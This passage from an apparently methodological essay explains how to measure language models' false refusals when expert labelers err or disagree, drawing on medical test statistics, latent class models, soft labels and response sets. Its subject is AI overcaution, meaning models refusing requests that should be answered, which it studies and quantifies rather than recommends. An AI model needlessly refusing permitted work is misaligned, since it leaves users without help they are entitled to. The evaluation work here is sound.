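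Narrow criteria also create the problem of deciding when they apply. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians over 11 rounds to refine 22 criteria for chatbots that talk to teenagers. Three clinicians then reviewed each of 30 conversations, and at least two of them agreed on 612 of 658 judgments. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most of the judgments were about whether a criterion was relevant to the conversation at all. With only two options, at least two of three people always agree. A refusal rubric with a long list of exceptions could produce a similarly reassuring figure.

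### 60,896 judgments by physicians

HealthBench has a much larger set of expert judgments. For each case, physicians read a conversation and a model's response and decided whether the response met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases using 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The researchers used a statistical model to divide the variance in the labels by source. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4%, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and numerical representations of the text did little to predict which cases physicians would disagree about.

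The 81.8% includes more than disagreement. The model had no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes variation on which physicians agreed, as when both said that one response met a criterion and another didn't. The disagreement rate gives a better estimate. When two people vote yes or no on the same case, the variance within the case averages half the rate at which they differ. That is about 0.11 here, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore makes up roughly 60% of the variance, which corresponds to an alpha of just under 0.4. These physicians still didn't agree well, though they agreed better than the psychiatrists did.

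Physicians had also labeled some of the prompts by whether they involved uncertainty, and what kind. These labels show where some of this disagreement came from.

| Type of prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. In another set of 3,230 cases, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of those with too little context and 25.8% of those with enough.

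This supports the idea that missing information causes disagreement, but nobody tested it by adding the missing facts. The prompts that lacked context may have differed in other ways too. Physicians disagreed most, on 30.0% of cases, when the criteria concerned whether a model should ask for more context, so the type of criterion may explain part of the gap. The three categories together explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation could come from slips or from one physician's reaction to one case, but there is no way to distinguish these because no physician judged the same case twice.

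The null result for medical uncertainty is less surprising than it sounds. If nobody knows whether a treatment works, and the criterion is whether the response admits this, two physicians can easily agree that the response meets the criterion. They might disagree if asked whether the model should have recommended the treatment.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies seem to conflict, because one traces disagreement to the experts' personal philosophies and the other finds that the expert's identity hardly matters.

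Part of the explanation is the type of question. The psychiatrists scored broad qualities out of five, so each had to decide what "empathy" or "boundaries" required. HealthBench physicians answered yes or no to criteria that other physicians had approved, which meant much of the argument about standards had already taken place.

The 2.4% also measures only general strictness. An expert can be strict about one thing and relaxed about another, as Rater C was about disclaimers and harm, and the two partly cancel out. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the criterion's share of the variance split in half once they allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others. This suggests that these differences account for roughly 8% of the variance, over three times as much as general strictness. One physician's unusual rule about disclaimers would also barely affect the total for 186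 physicians, but on a panel of three it affects a third of the scores.

The number of raters per case matters too. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, so nearly every disagreement was a tie. We can't tell from a tie which physician held the unusual view, or whether a larger group would have split the same way.

The psychiatrists scored the quality of responses and the HealthBench physicians checked responses against criteria, but a should-refuse label is a judgment about the request. The label is yes-or-no, like a HealthBench criterion, but a vague rubric can leave it as open to interpretation as the boundaries factor. Since neither study measured should-refuse labels, their percentages shouldn't be applied to refusals, though the same tests can be used.

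### Inferring an expert's unstated rule

Rater C's rule about disclaimers became known only through an interview after all the scoring was done. Interviews are slow, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer such rules from the labels alone.

The method starts with a list of features that a text might contain, such as a mention of weapons or a model changing the subject. A language model or a similar tool marks which features each text contains. For each person, a simple program looks for combinations of features that predict that person's "unsafe" labels. The result is a short list of rules, called an annotator policy model, that researchers can compare with other people's.

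As a check, the researchers had a language model label texts while playing two imaginary people, one who considered weapons safe and one who considered drugs safe. The rules inferred from the labels correctly showed this difference. In one dataset, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of the labels from five ordinary language models, so they left a good deal unexplained.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to a dataset in which 123 people had each judged whether a chatbot's responses were safe in the same 350 conversations. They compared each person's rules with rules inferred from safety experts' labels, and found several kinds of divergence:

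- Some people labeled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. They had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject and did not openly refuse or correct the user. The experts had labeled these responses safe, but the instructions didn't make clear whether changing the subject was enough.
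- Others objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which the instructions also left unclear.

A majority vote would have overruled all of these people without showing why they disagreed. Clearer instructions could correct the misunderstanding, but resolving the other objections requires deciding what counts as safe.

The researchers also inferred rules for demographic groups. For example, millennials were more likely than older people to label a response unsafe when the chatbot replied warmly to a user's claim that the Earth was flat and then changed the subject. The researchers say these differences may reflect different values, but warn against using them to predict what any individual thinks.

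Some of the inferred rules may be coincidences. A rule that combines three or four features may match only one or two of the 350 conversations, and a program searching a long list of features will find some combinations by chance. The method also shows what people disagree about but not why, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. A rule such as "unsafe if the chatbot asks a follow-up question" could come from a considered view about risk or from a careless reading of the instructions.

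For a panel that labels refusals, the inferred rules would be most useful as questions for the experts. Suppose the program finds that one malware specialist says "refuse" whenever a request contains working code. Without mentioning the rule, the evaluator can ask her to label 20 new pairs of requests, where the two requests in each pair differ only in whether they include the code. If her new labels don't follow the rule, it probably matched her earlier labels by coincidence. If they do, the evaluator can show her the rule. She may say that she hadn't noticed the habit and doesn't agree with it, in which case some of her earlier labels should be reviewed. Or she may explain why code makes a request more dangerous. Her colleagues can then respond to that reason, and if they still disagree once everyone has the same facts, the evaluator has good reason to record those requests as contested.

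## Correcting error rates when experts make mistakes

Some requests have a right answer that experts occasionally miss. A provider's written rules may clearly forbid a request, or a document may plainly lack the fact a user wants, yet a hurried expert can still choose the wrong label. Such mistakes distort the model's measured error rates, but evaluators who know roughly how often the panel errs can sometimes estimate the true rates.

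### How a fallible panel changes a model's score

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 requests, of which the model should refuse 200. The model decides correctly on 90% of each kind. The expert panel has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly labels 160 of the 200 and 760 of the other 800. We assume for now that the model's errors are independent of the panel's, meaning that the model is no more likely to go wrong on the requests that the panel mislabels.

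| Right decision | Panel's label | Requests | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 160 | 144 | 16 |
| Refuse | Answer | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Answer | Refuse | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Answer | Answer | 760 | 76 | 684 |

The evaluator can't see the first column. Of the 200 requests that the panel labels "refuse", the model refuses 144 + 4 = 148, so its sensitivity appears to be 74%. Of the 800 that the panel labels "answer", the model answers 4 + 684 = 688, so its specificity appears to be 86%. The false-positive rate therefore appears to be 14%, but it is actually 10%. Of the 112 apparent false positives, 36 are correct refusals.

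In general, let π be the share of requests that deserve a refusal, Se and Sp the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se′ and Sp′ the panel's. Then

apparent sensitivity = [π·Se′·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp′)(1 − Sp)] / [π·Se′ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp′)]

apparent specificity = [π(1 − Se′)(1 − Se) + (1 − π)·Sp′·Sp] / [π(1 − Se′) + (1 − π)·Sp′].

Each denominator is the share of requests to which the panel gives that label, and each numerator is the share to which both the panel and the model give it. A perfect model would score 80% and 95% against this panel. Its measured false-positive rate would therefore be 5%, and a developer who tried to get below that would be training the model to copy the panel's mistakes.

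How much panel errors distort the estimates depends on π. If only 1% of requests deserved a refusal, most of the panel's "refuse" labels would be mistakes, and the same model would appear to have a sensitivity of 21%. Its apparent specificity would be 89.8%, which is nearly correct. Independent panel errors therefore barely change a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic, but they can make a sensitivity estimate far too low.

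Errors like these have led researchers to reject good tests. They discarded a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, because its specificity was only 73.1% when they treated laboratory culture as always correct. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* that culture detects only about 62% of infections and that the blood test's specificity is about 95%. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) mention a 1971 study of computer diagnosis of lung disease as a case where treating the physician as always correct overstated the computer's errors.

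### When the model and the panel make the same mistakes

The assumption that a model's errors are independent of the experts' is doubtful for refusals. The model may have learned from labels written by people much like the panel, and alarming words may mislead both. Errors they share are counted as agreement, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

The next table keeps the model's true accuracy at 90% and the panel's at 80% and 95%, and changes only how many mistakes the model and the panel share.

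| Overlap | Both wrongly say "answer" | Both wrongly say "refuse" | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4 | 4 | 74% | 86% |
| Halfway | 12 | 22 | 87% | 89.3% |
| Largest possible | 20 | 40 | 100% | 92.5% |

In the middle row the two biases nearly cancel, but only by luck, and the evaluator couldn't tell from their own data. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) likewise point out in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that the bias for medical tests can go in either direction, depending on how the reference's errors fall among the four cells. A developer can't assume that a fallible panel has made its model look worse than it is.

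### Correcting the figures with algebra

If the errors are independent and the evaluator knows the panel's accuracy, perhaps from a separate set of requests with known answers, simple algebra recovers the model's true rates. In the example the model refused 260 requests, and the panel labeled 148 of these "refuse". Let x be the number of refusals that were right. The panel would label 80% of those "refuse", along with 5% of the rest, so

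0.8x + 0.05(260 − x) = 148,

which gives x = 135/0.75 = 180. The same equation for all 1,000 requests, 200 of which the panel labeled "refuse", shows that 150/0.75 = 200 deserved a refusal. The model's sensitivity is therefore 180/200, or 90%. Its other 80 refusals were mistakes, out of 800 requests that it should have answered, so the false-positive rate is 10%.

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave this kind of adjustment for estimating how common a disease is. Gart and Buck published formulas for a test's accuracy in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published another pair in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) shows that the 1966 and 1981 methods are equivalent, and both give the right answer here.

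They also tested a 1996 formula by Brenner, which changes the apparent 74% and 86% to 62% and 83%. The formula has the same form as the equations for apparent accuracy above, so it adds the panel's errors a second time instead of removing them. In simulations with independent errors, it did worse than no correction.

Even the sound formula needs accurate inputs. The 0.75 in the denominator is the panel's Youden's J, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error. If the evaluator assumed a panel specificity of 97% instead of 95%, the model's corrected sensitivity would be 82%. Assuming a specificity of 90% would give 122%, which is impossible. The corrected false-positive rate is more stable because it depends only on the panel's sensitivity. Assuming a panel sensitivity of 70% gives a rate of 6.8%, and assuming 90% gives 12.3%.

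Real data can also produce impossible results. In a dental study that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalyzed, examiners had judged by eye that 92% of teeth had early decay. The correction raised that figure to 120% and cut the specificity of a laser device from 81% to 4%. The examiners' assumed accuracy came from earlier studies and probably didn't fit these teeth.

The formula also fails when the model and the panel share errors. In the "halfway" row above, the uncorrected false-positive rate is 10.7%, close to the true 10%. The correction lowers it to 5.7% because it assumes that the panel's errors have inflated the model's measured rate.

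Evaluators now use the same algebra for automated judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a human-labeled sample, then corrects the judge's overall figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one such sample for several models assumes the judge errs in the same way on all of them. That looks risky for refusals, since the judge that Zahraei and colleagues checked made most of its errors on a few models. The algebra also can't correct the figures of a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a judge and concludes that, without independent human labels, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

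### Rechecking only the disputed requests

An evaluator who doesn't know the panel's accuracy might ask another expert to review the requests on which the model and the panel disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. It has a built-in bias, although it seems efficient because either the model or the panel must be wrong about each of those requests.

With independent errors, the model and the panel disagree on 164 of the 1,000 requests. A referee who never made mistakes would find that the model was right on 72 of them, 36 refusals and 36 answers. The model's measured sensitivity would rise from 74% to 92% and its specificity from 86% to 90.5%. Both figures are much closer to the true rates but slightly too high, because the referee reviews only disagreements and never sees the eight requests that the model and the panel both got wrong.

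With the largest possible overlap, the referee would miss 60 such requests. Rechecking would lower the apparent false-positive rate from 7.5% to 5.1%, further from the true rate of 10%.

The bias always favors the model, as it does when a panel reviews only the alleged false positives. It can make a model with no skill look slightly skilled. A model that refused 20% of requests at random would have a J of 0 against this panel, but its J would rise to 0.09 after an infallible referee reviewed the disputed requests.

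Discrepant analysis, which uses an extra test to settle cases where two tests disagree, is typically not recommended, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019). Some researchers still run the extra test but don't use it to change the score. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, two tests for respiratory infections disagreed on 86 results, and a third test agreed with the new one on 55 of them. The researchers reported this but didn't reclassify any results, partly because they had run the third test only on the disagreements.

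A better design also sends the referee some requests on which the model and the panel agree. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with 3,000 invented specimens. They take 200 from each of the four cells, apply an error-free test, and scale the results up to the size of each cell. This puts the new test's sensitivity at 95.6%, compared with 90% against the original reference. The 800 extra tests give about the same precision as 1,450 tests on specimens chosen without regard to cell.

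For refusals, the referee should see agreed and disputed requests mixed together, without knowing which are which. The agreed refusals deserve particular attention. If the model and the panel shared as many errors as possible, they would both be wrong on 40 of the 200 requests they agree to refuse, and a random sample of 50 of those requests would contain about ten of the errors. A human referee also makes mistakes, though, and if those mistakes resemble the panel's, this design will miss some of the shared errors.

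### Estimating everyone's accuracy at once

Latent class models need neither a referee nor a known accuracy for the panel. They treat the right answer as a hidden (latent) category and estimate the error rates and hidden answers that best explain all the experts' labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed the best-known version and applied it to ratings by five anesthetists of patients' fitness for surgery.

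The method needs at least as many independent counts as unknowns. Two raters who label the same requests produce four counts, only three of which are independent once the total is known. But there are five unknowns: two error rates for each rater, plus the share of requests that deserve a refusal. Three raters give seven independent counts and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives a real example in which three radiologists looked at chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The last column of the table shows the result of the first round of calculation. The calculation works the same way if "thickening" means "should refuse" and the radiologists are experts labeling requests.

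| Readers who reported thickening | Workers | Majority verdict | Estimated chance of thickening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | No | 0.03% |
| Only Reader 1 | 23 | No | 10.5% |
| Only Reader 2 | 59 | No | 2.2% |
| Only Reader 3 | 21 | No | 10.4% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | Yes | 90.3% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | Yes | 97.9% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | Yes | 90.2% |
| All three | 34 | Yes | 99.97% |

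1. Treat the majority verdict as provisionally correct. That gives 76 workers with thickening (4.5%) and 1,616 without. By this standard Reader 1 missed 14.5% of the cases, Reader 2 missed 25% and Reader 3 missed 15.8%. Their false alarm rates were 1.4%, 3.7% and 1.3%.
2. Use these rates to reconsider each worker. If a worker has thickening, the chance that only Reader 1 reports it is 0.855 × 0.25 × 0.158, or 3.4%. If he doesn't, the chance is 0.014 × 0.963 × 0.987, or about 1.4%. Thickening is rare, so weight these by 4.5% and 95.5%. The chance that such a worker has thickening comes to 10.5%.
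3. Recalculate the error rates with these chances as weights. The 23 workers whom only Reader 1 flagged now count as 2.4 cases and 20.6 non-cases. Across all the workers there are 79.7 cases, and Reader 2's miss rate rises to 29.7%.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the estimates stop changing. Walter and Irwig's final estimates are that 5.4% of workers had thickening and that the three readers missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of those cases. Because few workers had thickening, the miss rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, and the readers' true miss rates may not differ. A refusal test set with few requests that should be refused would give similarly imprecise miss rates.

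An evaluator can estimate an AI model's false-positive rate by including the model as one of the raters. With only two raters, Hui and Walter's method may still work. It uses two groups, one where the condition is more common than in the other, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. But it assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both groups. Refusal test sets can badly violate that assumption. For example, Claude 3 Opus refused few prompts in the full OR-Bench set but nearly all of those in its hard subset, although the benchmark counted both as safe.

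Latent class models usually assume that raters' errors are independent given the right answer. This is unlikely for borderline requests, which tend to mislead all the raters at once. But in the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence did much less harm than treating an imperfect test as perfect. The models are therefore a reasonable choice for questions of fact, such as whether a request breaks a clearly written rule.

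### One hidden truth

The assumption that causes the most trouble when judging refusals is that every rater is trying to detect the same thing. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, call this assumption critical for combining studies that used different tests. Experts with different refusal thresholds violate it even if none of them makes a mistake.

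Suppose three such experts label 1,000 requests. All three would refuse 100 and answer 800. The other 100 carry a risk that two of the experts accept and the third, who is stricter, does not. A latent class model fits these labels perfectly by assigning the two lenient experts an error rate of zero and the strict one a false-positive rate of 100/900, or 11%, even though they disagree because their values differ.

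Adding an AI model that happens to share the strict expert's threshold puts two raters on each side. The best fit under independence then reverses the verdict, although no expert has changed a label. It treats all 200 requests that the strict pair would refuse as deserving refusal, and estimates that each lenient expert misses half of them.

Walter and Irwig saw the same ambiguity in the X-ray data. They write that Reader 2 might be less accurate or might be using different diagnostic strategies. Readers 1 and 3 might also be making some of the same mistakes, which would make Reader 2 look worse by comparison. With three readers, the model uses all seven numbers, so none are left to test these explanations against each other.

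Low agreement alone is therefore a poor reason to use these methods for refusals. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's model, or a related one that also estimates each item's difficulty, when several AI models label the same material and their kappa is below 0.4. That may work well if each item has a right answer. On a panel that judges refusals, a kappa that low could equally mean that the experts hold different values, so an evaluator should investigate that possibility before using either model.

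### Why a good fit isn't enough

With four or more raters, researchers can compare the combinations of labels that a latent class model predicts with those that actually occur. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) reports this comparison for five tests for campylobacter, a gut bacterium, in 623 patients. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent predicted that about 34 patients would be positive on all five tests, but 41 were. A model that let all the tests share errors predicted 42 but failed the overall tests of fit. A third model, which let only the three tests that use similar chemistry share errors, predicted 40 and narrowly passed the overall tests of fit, though it failed a check on two pairs of tests.

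The researchers could use biology to decide which tests were likely to be wrong on the same cases. An evaluator of refusals would have to rely on weaker clues, such as which experts trained together or which AI models learned from similar text.

Passing such checks doesn't prove that a model's estimates are correct. The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cites two studies in which models with different assumptions about shared errors all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. One is Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004). An evaluator should therefore fit several plausible models and publish the range of false-positive rates. If one model gives 4% and another gives 11%, the evaluator can't tell from the labels which is right.

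Outside evidence can sometimes show whether estimated error rates are accurate. Hui and Walter estimated that two skin tests for tuberculosis missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In an earlier study of 362 patients with infections confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. For refusals, evaluators can run a similar check with requests whose correct label they know in advance, such as questions about documents from which they have removed the answer. They can't do this when the label depends on how much risk is acceptable, because more than one label may be defensible.

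## Reporting error rates when more than one answer is defensible

Experts may still disagree about a request after they have corrected their mistakes, seen the same facts and agreed on what the rubric means. An evaluator can call a refusal of that request a false positive, but has to say by whose standard, as in "a false positive for anyone who accepts a 1% risk of misuse". Otherwise, readers may think the model got a fact wrong.

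### One model and 100 contested prompts

Suppose a test set has 500 prompts, and the experts disagree about 100 of them.

| Prompts | Number | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly should answer | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| Clearly should refuse | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Contested | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The simplest way to report the result is to drop the contested prompts. The false-positive rate is then 30/200, or 15%, and the false-negative rate is 20/200, or 10%. Both rates are correct for the remaining 400 prompts, but users will keep sending requests like the 100 that were dropped. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, object to this kind of filtering because it removes the hardest items and hides opinions that users hold.

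It is also easy to abuse. If an evaluator looked at the model's 30 needless refusals and then decided that 20 of those prompts were contested, the false-positive rate would fall to 10/180, or 5.6%. Evaluators should therefore settle the list of contested prompts before they run any model.

At the other extreme, an evaluator can work out the rates for every possible labeling of the contested prompts. Say that a of the 60 contested prompts the model refused, and b of the 40 it answered, get the label "should answer". Then

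false-positive rate = (30 + a) / (200 + a + b)

false-negative rate = (60 − b) / (300 − a − b).

Both rates are lowest, at 12.5% and 7.7%, when every contested label agrees with the model (a = 0, b = 40), and highest, at 34.6% and 25%, when every contested label contradicts it (a = 60, b = 0). These ranges are safe because they require no assumptions about the experts, but they are probably wider than necessary. There may be no one who disagrees with the model about all 100 contested prompts, as the upper ends require.

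The experts' votes can narrow the ranges. Suppose that on a panel of five, two strict experts would refuse all 100 contested prompts and two lenient ones would answer them all. The fifth would refuse 40 and answer 60, and the model refused 30 prompts from each group.

| Method | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the contested prompts | 15% (30/200) | 10% (20/200) |
| Try every possible labeling | 12.5% to 34.6% | 7.7% to 25% |
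| Majority vote | 23.1% (60/260) | 12.5% (30/240) |
| Strict experts' standard | 15% (30/200) | 20% (60/300) |
| Fifth expert's standard | 23.1% (60/260) | 12.5% (30/240) |
| Lenient experts' standard | 30% (90/300) | 10% (20/200) |
| Soft labels | 23.8% (60/252) | 15.3% (38/248) |

### Majority vote

A majority vote gives every prompt one label and the model one pair of error rates. In this example it reproduces the fifth expert's opinions, because the other four split evenly. If another strict expert replaced her, the false-positive rate would drop from 23.1% to 15%.

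Majority voting works best when most disagreements are mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes "noise", which is disagreement caused by lapses in attention or unclear guidelines, from "signal", which is disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Voting removes a lot of noise, but it also removes signal. Majority voting still suits a panel with the authority to set policy.

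The rule for combining votes doesn't have to be a simple majority. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators judged 600 responses, and a response counted as a non-refusal only if all three labeled it one. By that rule, models trained with three different methods had needless refusal rates of 21.5%, 15% and 10%. These are the highest rates any voting rule could produce from the same votes, because one annotator was enough to make a response count as a refusal. A lopsided rule like this is fine if the paper states it, since readers can then see whether it raises or lowers the rates.

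### A separate row for contested prompts

An evaluator could instead report error rates of 15% and 10% for the clear prompts and add that the model refused 60 of the 100 contested ones. The 60% describes how cautious the model is where experts disagree, not how often it is wrong. This caution can vary a lot between models that do equally well on the clear prompts.

This is probably the best default for a public benchmark. It doesn't commit anyone to a standard, and readers can use the three rows to calculate the full range, or the rates for someone who would refuse all the contested prompts or answer them all. The main risk is that people will quote only the 15%, so the number of contested prompts should appear next to it.

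### One table for each standard

If the experts hold a few recognizable standards, the evaluator can score the model against each. The false-positive rate then ranges from 15% to 30% and the false-negative rate from 10% to 20%, both narrower than the ranges across all possible labelings. CyberDualEval's adjustable threshold does the same with risk levels instead of named experts.

Separate tables also show that the strict experts count fewer false positives and more false negatives than the lenient ones. A developer who advertised 15% false positives and 10% false negatives would take the first figure from the strict standard and the second from the lenient one, and no expert on the panel accepts both. Dropping the contested prompts produces these same two figures.

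The choice of standard may affect one error rate much more than the other. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model safety, compared two automated judges. Their figures for over-refusal correlated at 0.990, but their figures for harmful compliance on borderline responses correlated at only 0.356. These judges assessed models' responses, and experts who label requests may behave differently. If a panel of experts showed the same pattern, a report might need only one false-positive rate but a separate false-negative rate for each standard.

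Separate tables are most useful to readers who already know which standard they hold, such as a hospital with its own rules on drug information. If 20 experts each drew the line in a slightly different place, few people would read all 20 tables.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the share of votes for each answer. If two of five experts would refuse a prompt, the prompt counts as 0.4 of a should-refuse prompt and 0.6 of a should-answer one. In the example, 60 of the contested prompts have two votes for refusal and 40 have three. The should-answer total is 200 + (60 × 0.6) + (40 × 0.4), or 252. The model's refusals account for 30 + (30 × 0.6) + (30 × 0.4), or 60 of these, which gives a false-positive rate of 23.8%. Adding up the five experts' separate tables gives the same rate.

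Soft labels are a good choice when the panel is a sample of a larger group whose opinions matter, such as practicing pharmacists. They also preserve the difference between a 3–2 and a 5–0 vote, which is lost under majority voting.

However, no model can score zero against them. A model that sided with the majority on all 500 prompts would still have a false-positive rate of 6.3% (16/252) and a false-negative rate of 9.7% (24/248), because any decision on a contested prompt contradicts at least one panelist. Evaluators should publish these minimums too, because readers will otherwise compare 23.8% with zero, which no model could achieve.

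A soft label of 0.4 is also hard to interpret. Two of the five experts may firmly believe the model should refuse, or they may have clicked the wrong button, or all five may think either response is fine. Researchers can estimate how many votes are slips, or ask experts directly whether they would accept both responses.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues developed their method for software that detects toxic comments and misinformation. It estimates what share of people would agree with each of a classifier's decisions, after allowing for people sometimes contradicting themselves. To do this, it compares each decision with every annotator's "primary label", the one that person would choose most often if they labeled the item many times. The method treats a consistent minority as right by their own standards, whereas a latent class model treats them as mistaken.

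It has four steps:

1. Measure r, how often annotators give different labels when they see the same item twice.
2. Calculate p, the chance that any one label differs from that person's primary label. With two possible labels, a person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so r = 2p(1 − p). This gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
3. Remove the expected slips from the votes. If a share v of annotators chose a label, the estimated share for whom it is the primary label is (v − p) / (1 − 2p), or zero if that is negative.
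4. Draw new labels from the adjusted shares, at least ten per item, and score the classifier against them.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments that annotators had rated for toxicity. Where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18. Correcting for these slips changes a 60–40 vote to roughly 65–35, so they explain only a small part of the split.

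Classifiers looked much worse after the correction. The researchers trained one using a popular design from a public competition. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.973 to 0.726, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its sensitivity fell from 82.7% to 49.9%. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority would have had an AUC of only 0.734, so the trained one could hardly have improved. The hypothetical classifier would still have been 99.7% accurate at deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a task that leaves less room for opinion.

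The lower scores mean that many people would disagree with the classifier's decisions, as they would with anybody's. They don't mean that half of all toxic comments got past it. The correction is approximate. Some annotators had labeled the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could check the method against those people's most frequent answers. The correction closed only 27.4% of the gap in accuracy and 35.5% of the gap in AUC.

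For refusals, the repeat labels that reveal experts' slips would also give r. A later paper, *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), uses annotators' backgrounds to try to separate slips from opinions, discarding careless labels while keeping consistent differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. A similar model might keep a consistent disagreement between malware analysts and lawyers, but a panel of five is far too small for that.

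Gordon and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the method. An annotator who usually chooses "toxic" may still find "not toxic" acceptable, but a classifier gets no credit for answering "not toxic".

### More than one correct response

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives credit for every acceptable answer. Its example is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" An American may read it as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may recognize a slur from the Second World War. Both "yes" and "no" are therefore correct answers, each under a reasonable reading, to whether the sentence is derogatory. Scoring a model against only one of them makes the model look less accurate than it is.

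Guerdan and colleagues oppose deleting such items because many people consider safety questions inherently subjective. They suggest reporting lower and upper bounds on the model's accuracy, which tighten as the evaluator learns more. In the 500-prompt example, the model matches the majority label on 410 prompts, or 82%. Suppose the majority's answer is always acceptable, but up to 100 prompts have a second acceptable answer.

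- If the evaluator doesn't know which prompts these are, they could include all 90 of the model's apparent errors. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 100%.
- If the evaluator knows that only the contested prompts can have two acceptable answers, the 50 errors on clear prompts stay errors. The upper limit falls to 90%.

Crediting both answers on every contested prompt would be too generous, though. The strict experts may think that answering some of these prompts is a serious mistake, not a reasonable alternative, so the evaluator has to ask whether they do.

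### Forced choice and response sets

Most labeling forms make experts pick one option, a format researchers call forced choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking for a "response set" instead, in which the expert marks every option they consider reasonable. For refusals, the form could ask both "Would it be reasonable to refuse?" and "Would it be reasonable to answer?" The expert would have to say yes to at least one.

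Forcing experts to choose one answer can hide large differences in their opinions and exaggerate small ones. Here is how ten experts might respond to three prompts.

| What the experts think | Forced votes (refuse–answer) | Would accept a refusal | Would accept an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five insist on refusing and five on answering | 5–5 | 5 | 5 |
| All accept either, and they pick at random | 5–5 | 10 | 10 |
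| All accept either, and they pick "refuse" to be safe | 10–0 | 10 | 10 |

The 10–0 vote is the most misleading. That prompt would enter the test set as a clear should-refuse case, and a model's answer to it would count as a false negative even though all ten experts consider an answer reasonable. A prompt can therefore be contested even when the vote is unanimous, and recounting the votes would not reveal this.

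Guerdan and colleagues write this process as O = F(Eθ). θ is the share of people who hold each response set when they think carefully, E describes how often they make mistakes in reporting it, and F describes how they choose one option from the set. The result, O, is the forced vote the evaluator sees.

If experts make no slips, the share of votes for refusal is R + fM, where R is the share of experts who accept only a refusal, M is the share who accept either response, and f is the chance that an expert who accepts either will pick "refuse". A 70% vote for refusal could mean that 70% of experts accept only a refusal, or that 30% do and another 40% accept either response but always pick "refuse" when forced to choose. Both cases produce the same vote, so polling more experts wouldn't show which is true.

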